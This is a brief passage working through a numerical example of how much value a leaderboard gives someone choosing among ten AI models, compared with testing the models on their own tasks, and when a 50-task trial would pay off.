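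In the running example, if a reader picks the top model of ten from a perfect leaderboard, its expected advantage over a randomly chosen model is 0.46 points per task. Perfect knowledge of the reader's own taste would raise this to 0.65. The leaderboard therefore provides 71% of the possible benefit without any testing by the reader, and testing can add at most 0.19 points per task. A trial of 50 tasks on each of the leading models could easily be worthwhile for someone with thousands of tasks ahead, but someone with only twenty tasks could not complete it.
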